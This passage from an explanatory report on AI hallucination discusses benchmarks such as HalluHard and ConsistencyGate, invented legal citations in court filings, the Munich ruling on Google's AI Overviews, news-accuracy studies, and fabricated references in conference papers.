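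Steering worked less well outside these tests. On questions about long conversations, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 32.8% to 34.2%, far below the 60.3% the model reached with the whole conversation in its prompt. Gemma did no better with steering on the second set of facts. Preparing each memory took about half a minute on one graphics processor, and the largest store held 3,000 memories. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT or Claude.

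### When the source is real but the claim is not in it

Fan and colleagues give an example of the error that HalluHard is meant to detect. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA's rules require answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would miss the error.

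HalluHard has 950 opening questions in four domains, all reviewed by experts:

- **Legal cases (250):** 200 come from an earlier study of legal research tools, described below. A language model wrote the other 50 in the style of past Californian bar exams.
- **Research questions (250):** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000.
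- **Medical guidelines (250):** GPT-5-mini wrote these from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, a British health body.
- **Coding (200):** these ask for programs in Python, Scala, R or Elixir.

After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

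For the first three domains, a judging system built on GPT-5-mini extracts claims that come with a reference. It searches for the source in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination:

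hallucination rate = claims that fail either check ÷ claims checked

Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains any of these, and the hallucination rate is the share of such responses. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the other domains and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per domain.

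The overall rate is the plain average of the four domain rates. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, it is (33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) ÷ 4 = 30.2%. This average mixes shares of claims with shares of whole responses, so it isn't the chance that any particular claim is unsupported.

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
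| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medical questions. With search, hallucination rates rose slightly for Opus on coding and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, though both increases are small enough to be chance. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the figures describe early 2026.

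For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last row of this table equals all the hallucinated claims minus the wrong references.

| Share of claims, research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content not supported | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
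| Correct reference, content not supported | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the wrong references from GPT-5.2's and Opus's answers. But with search, GPT-5.2 still made almost as many claims that a correctly cited source didn't support as it did without it. Because it had more correct references, the share of them with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

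Checking only whether the references are right would therefore catch about one in eight of the hallucinated claims that GPT-5.2 makes with search, and about one in four of Opus's. Finding the rest requires reading the source.

Part of the problem is that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that sees only a title and a short extract has to guess at the details or leave them out. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think explains the gap between them. If so, some of Opus's lead may come from citing sources it could read.

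The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other about the content of 92.5% of the claims, and the judge agreed with their shared verdict on 87.9%. SAFE, the older checker that reads only search snippets, matched their verdict on 81.8%. Since the judge differs from people on about one claim in eight, a rate of 29.5% could easily be several points off, but an error of that size is much too small to explain the drop from 83.9%.

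### Errors that return later in the conversation

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model builds on its own mistakes because its earlier answers stay in the prompt. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared in later turns.

So at least 80% of the wrong references did not return, and direct repetition can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may be harder, since they tend to ask for more detail. Researchers could test this by correcting the first answer before continuing and checking whether the later hallucination rates fall. In coding, the rates fell over the conversation. Requests usually narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left less room for invention.

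More reasoning did not consistently reduce hallucination. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, but it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, which may cancel out some of the benefit of reasoning.

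### Legal research tools

The earlier legal study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, 2024; journal version 2025), tested commercial products that retrieve cases from professional legal databases. The makers of some of these products had advertised them as free of invented citations. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

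LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval helped, but the error rates are still far too high for lawyers to rely on the answers without reading the cases.

In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law. That test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The error resembles the mix-up between old and new notes, except that both versions have to stay in the database because lawyers still need overruled cases. A legal search system therefore has to record which cases are no longer good law.

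HalluHard reuses questions from this study. On legal cases, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6%. Comparing these rates directly with those of the older products makes the newer models look no better, which is unfair to them because HalluHard counts claims instead of whole answers, the models searched the open web, and later turns in the conversations added new questions. Invented cases have also reached real court filings.

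### When an assistant saves something false

Better search doesn't help once an assistant has saved a false note, because the assistant then retrieves that note more reliably. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) therefore checks each statement before saving it.

One system asks a language model to rate five times how strongly the source text supports a statement, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It saves the statement if the five ratings average at least 0.7.

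To test this, Zhang and Li took facts from real conversations and changed one detail in each, for example by saying someone moved from Germany instead of Sweden. They then presented the true and false versions in equal numbers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | True facts saved | False facts saved | False, as a share of those saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (50 true, 50 false), Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 34.1% |
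| Long conversations, Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 8 | 19.0% |
| Short conversations (41 true, 41 false), Qwen2.5-32B | 38 | 22 | 36.7% |
| Short conversations, Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 18 | 32.1% |

Without the check, half of the saved facts would have been false. Even with it, Qwen saved more than half of the false facts from the short conversations. It caught more false facts in the long conversations, but also rejected 42% of the true ones. The check requires explicit support, and people in long conversations often imply a fact or spread it over several remarks. Rejected facts can't be recovered, so an assistant using this check would lose a lot of what its user had told it.

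On short synthetic texts, 1.2% of the facts Qwen saved were false, and it rejected no true ones. Zhang and Li treat this as an upper limit on the method's performance, because the texts were unambiguous and some of the false statements openly contradicted themselves. The check probably suits notes taken from documents better than notes from conversations.

The set-up also favoured the check because Zhang and Li put the true facts into memory before the conversation tests, so each false version contradicted something already there. In ordinary use, the false version might arrive first, and the software might then reject the correction because it contradicts the stored error.

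Asking the same question more often makes little difference. On the synthetic texts, in a version with a variable threshold, going from one query to ten reduced the share of Qwen's saved facts that were false from 6.9% to 5.6%. With five queries, raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced it from 6.9% to 1.2%.

Repeated answers from one model aren't independent. If five independent checkers each had a 20% chance of approving a false statement, a majority would approve it only about 6% of the time. But if one model finds the statement plausible and scores it at about 0.9 every time, the average will be about 0.9 after five queries or five hundred. Averaging reduces the random variation in a model's answers but doesn't correct its misconceptions. FactTune's version without outside sources has the same weakness. Using a different model as the checker might help if it doesn't share the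 misconception.

Even a perfect check of this kind would establish only that the source supports the note. Under this rule, if a user gives the wrong date for a flight, the assistant should still save it.

### What better search would fix

Zhao and Wu's experiments with a larger store help separate failures of search from failures to use the results. They gave Qwen3-8B a store of 300 notes and retrieved two for each question by keyword. They then added a filter that used the address to remove notes about other subjects, and finally added the steering vectors.

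| Qwen3-8B, 300 notes | Correct on questions about a note | Known answers kept on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 83.3% | 64.9% |
| With the filter | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| With the filter and steering | 89.3% | 96.9% |

The filter fixed nearly all the damage to answers on other questions by keeping irrelevant notes out of the prompt, which is the search system's job. It did not improve answers to questions about the notes themselves. Steering improved those answers by 7 points, so in these cases the model had received the right note but hadn't used it.

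Better search should help when the system misses a page that contains the answer or finds a PDF it can't open. Labelling overruled cases and outdated notes should help in a similar way. But when no page contains the answer, the model has to detect this and abstain.

It is harder to say how many of HalluHard's unsupported claims better search would prevent, because the benchmark records what a model cited, and a model may cite a paper after seeing only its title and a few lines. To separate search errors from errors in using the sources, researchers could save the text that each search returned, or put the full source in the prompt and ask again. FACTS Grounding does something close to the second, and Gemini 3 Pro's failures there suggest that, at least for that model, a perfect search engine would still have left many errors.

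## Errors that reach courts, newsrooms and users

Benchmarks measure errors on questions researchers have chosen. Errors in ordinary use are harder to count because somebody has to notice them first. The largest public record of these errors comes from the courts, where opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to check.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side objected, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

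The case *Mata v. Avianca* is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026.

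Reports of the number of cases in the database sometimes differ because some cover the whole world and others only the United States. American Legal Blogger's figure of 1,598 for 9 June 2026 is worldwide. At the start of that month the database had 1,058 US cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By October it had 1,492, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

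Langham (2026) lists 11 US cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. But the worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third.

Neither the rise nor the fall shows how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. The count also depends on how many people use AI to write filings, how often courts catch the errors, and whether they mention them in a decision. In this invented example, the number of entries grows tenfold while the error rate falls by three-quarters:

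| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share of these that a court catches and reports | 10% | 40% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 200 |

Nobody knows the real values for the first two rows. For scale, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025.

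Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in court filings. Better models are a plausible cause, but some of the fall may reflect cases not yet added to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, but it had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. If Robert's figures all date from the same day, at least 33 of the added cases were from earlier quarters, so the totals for recent quarters may still rise.

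Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from these cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Courts catch misrepresented cases less easily than invented ones. In HalluHard, most errors that models with web search made on research questions also involved real sources. If legal tools are changing in the same way, the number of known cases could fall partly because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

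Other collections have different totals. In early June, when Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 entries, some only suspected or disputed. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because that depends on how much each group uses AI.

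The database can't be used to rank AI products either. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may simply reflect how many lawyers use them.

Invented material has also appeared in judges' own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that a law clerk drafted with AI. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and contained invented parts of a statute. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the resulting injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

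An error in a court document can spread because other systems treat the document as reliable. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake opinion's full text into their databases, with links from its citations, and removed it a few days later. A research tool that retrieved the text before then could have given a wrong answer even if it quoted the text accurately.

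### The Munich ruling

Two Munich publishing companies took Google to court over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. According to the publishers, a search in January 2026 for one company's name and the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked the company to subscription traps and frequent name changes.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the summary mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, so this was a faithfulness error as well as a factual hallucination. Chiang and Lee describe a similar mistake in biographies that merge two people with the same name.

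On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google argued that it wasn't responsible for third-party content and that users could check the links. The court held that an AI overview is Google's own content, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting services don't apply. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when ABP Live published *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

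The judgment is good evidence that this error happened and could damage a business, because both sides had a chance to contest the facts. It can't show how common such errors are. It also records that later searches produced a different summary, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

### Answers about the news

Journalists can estimate how common errors are by choosing the questions in advance and checking every answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

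At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. This isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes sourcing problems such as missing or misleading attribution, which were the most common type and affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and EBU counts outdated information among these as well as invented details. When minor problems are included, 81% of the answers had some fault, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

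Gemini raised the averages considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing problems in 72%. The EBU and BBC put the rate of significant sourcing problems below 25% for the other three assistants. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems and 17% for significant sourcing problems.

The study's main strength is that people who knew the news in each country read the answers. But they worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants reuse and which have an interest in proper attribution. The models are also more than a year old. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the later one, though the 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share, since the overall figure was 45%. Even this limited comparison suggests improvement within a year,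 so the 2025 results are a poor estimate of the error rate in late 2026.

### Asking the same question every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff read the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and fairness on civic questions.

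Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current, and gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Someone who relied on such an answer could misjudge what benefits or rights they have.

A chatbot could also be wrong one day and right the next. Full Fact describes a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Most benchmarks would probably miss an occasional failure like this if they asked each question only once. A chatbot that answers a question correctly nine times in ten would probably pass a single test, but it has less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 70 daily tests (0.9⁷⁰).

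When a chatbot's answer to the same question changes from one day to the next, the cause could be chance in how the model chooses its words, new search results or an update to the model. Asking the question 20 times in one afternoon would help separate chance from the other two. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects, too few to estimate a general error rate.

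### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to check than most claims, because a paper either exists or it doesn't. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases. If it finds no match, it searches the web before flagging the reference. They counted only references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, ignoring small errors such as a wrong year.

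Researchers scanned accepted papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and the computer security conference USENIX Security. Usually fewer than 1% of the references were bad. But papers have many references, and in 2025 roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two that were probably invented. Some of the papers had won awards.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, had found far fewer. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and confirmed at least 100 invented references. These were in 51 papers, or about 1%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Part of the difference is probably because GPTZero reported confirmed cases, while Russinovich and colleagues reported likely ones. The definition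 of an invented reference may also differ between the two programs.

The detector's own mistakes could explain some of it too. Suppose that every paper has 50 references, all of them real, and that the program's mistakes are independent:

| Real references wrongly flagged | Papers with at least two false flags |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 8.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about half of the "one in twenty" papers, while a rate of 0.1% would produce hardly any. Checking a random sample of the flagged references by hand would show which rate is closer to the true one. The web search in RefChecker's second step should reduce false alarms, especially for obscure reports that the databases omit.

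A bad reference doesn't prove that a model invented it, since people made mistakes in bibliographies long before ChatGPT. Russinovich and colleagues found that bad references increased at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence of AI's role than any single reference. The work cited in a bad reference may also be real. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. The model could then have filled in the missing details incorrectly.

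GPTZero also found at least one invented reference in 50 of 300 papers (17%) under review for ICLR. This share isn't comparable with the NeurIPS share because ICLR could still reject these papers. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the errors. ICLR later hired GPTZero to check submissions, so the company has a commercial interest in these findings. RefChecker is free to use, and one scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

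### Developers' own figures

OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes" prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Both figures come from internal evaluations. The announcement doesn't state how many prompts were used, whether people or a model graded the answers, or what either model's error rate was.

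Without those rates, a reduction of 52.5% could mean very different things for a user:

| False claims per 1,000, old model | False claims per 1,000, new model | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95 | 105 |
| 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In the first row, the new model would still be unsafe to rely on for medical advice, while in the last row, the old model was already right 99.5% of the time.

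OpenAI says the new model's replies are also shorter, which could account for most of the improvement if it counted false claims per answer rather than as a share of all claims. If the old model made 20 claims per answer, 10% of them false, and the new one made 10, 9.5% of them false, false claims per answer would fall by 52.5%, from 2 to 0.95, although each claim would be barely more reliable.

Users flagged these conversations because a model had already made a mistake. Some of those mistakes were presumably due to chance, so even the same model might do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison would have both models answer the prompts afresh, which OpenAI may have done.

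Grading also involves judgment calls that a percentage to one decimal place doesn't show. In an example from the announcement, GPT-5.5 Instant tells a user that a piece of algebra is correct, then notices an error and solves the problem properly. OpenAI rightly presents this as the better of two answers, but a grader counting false claims would have to decide whether to include the retracted first sentence.
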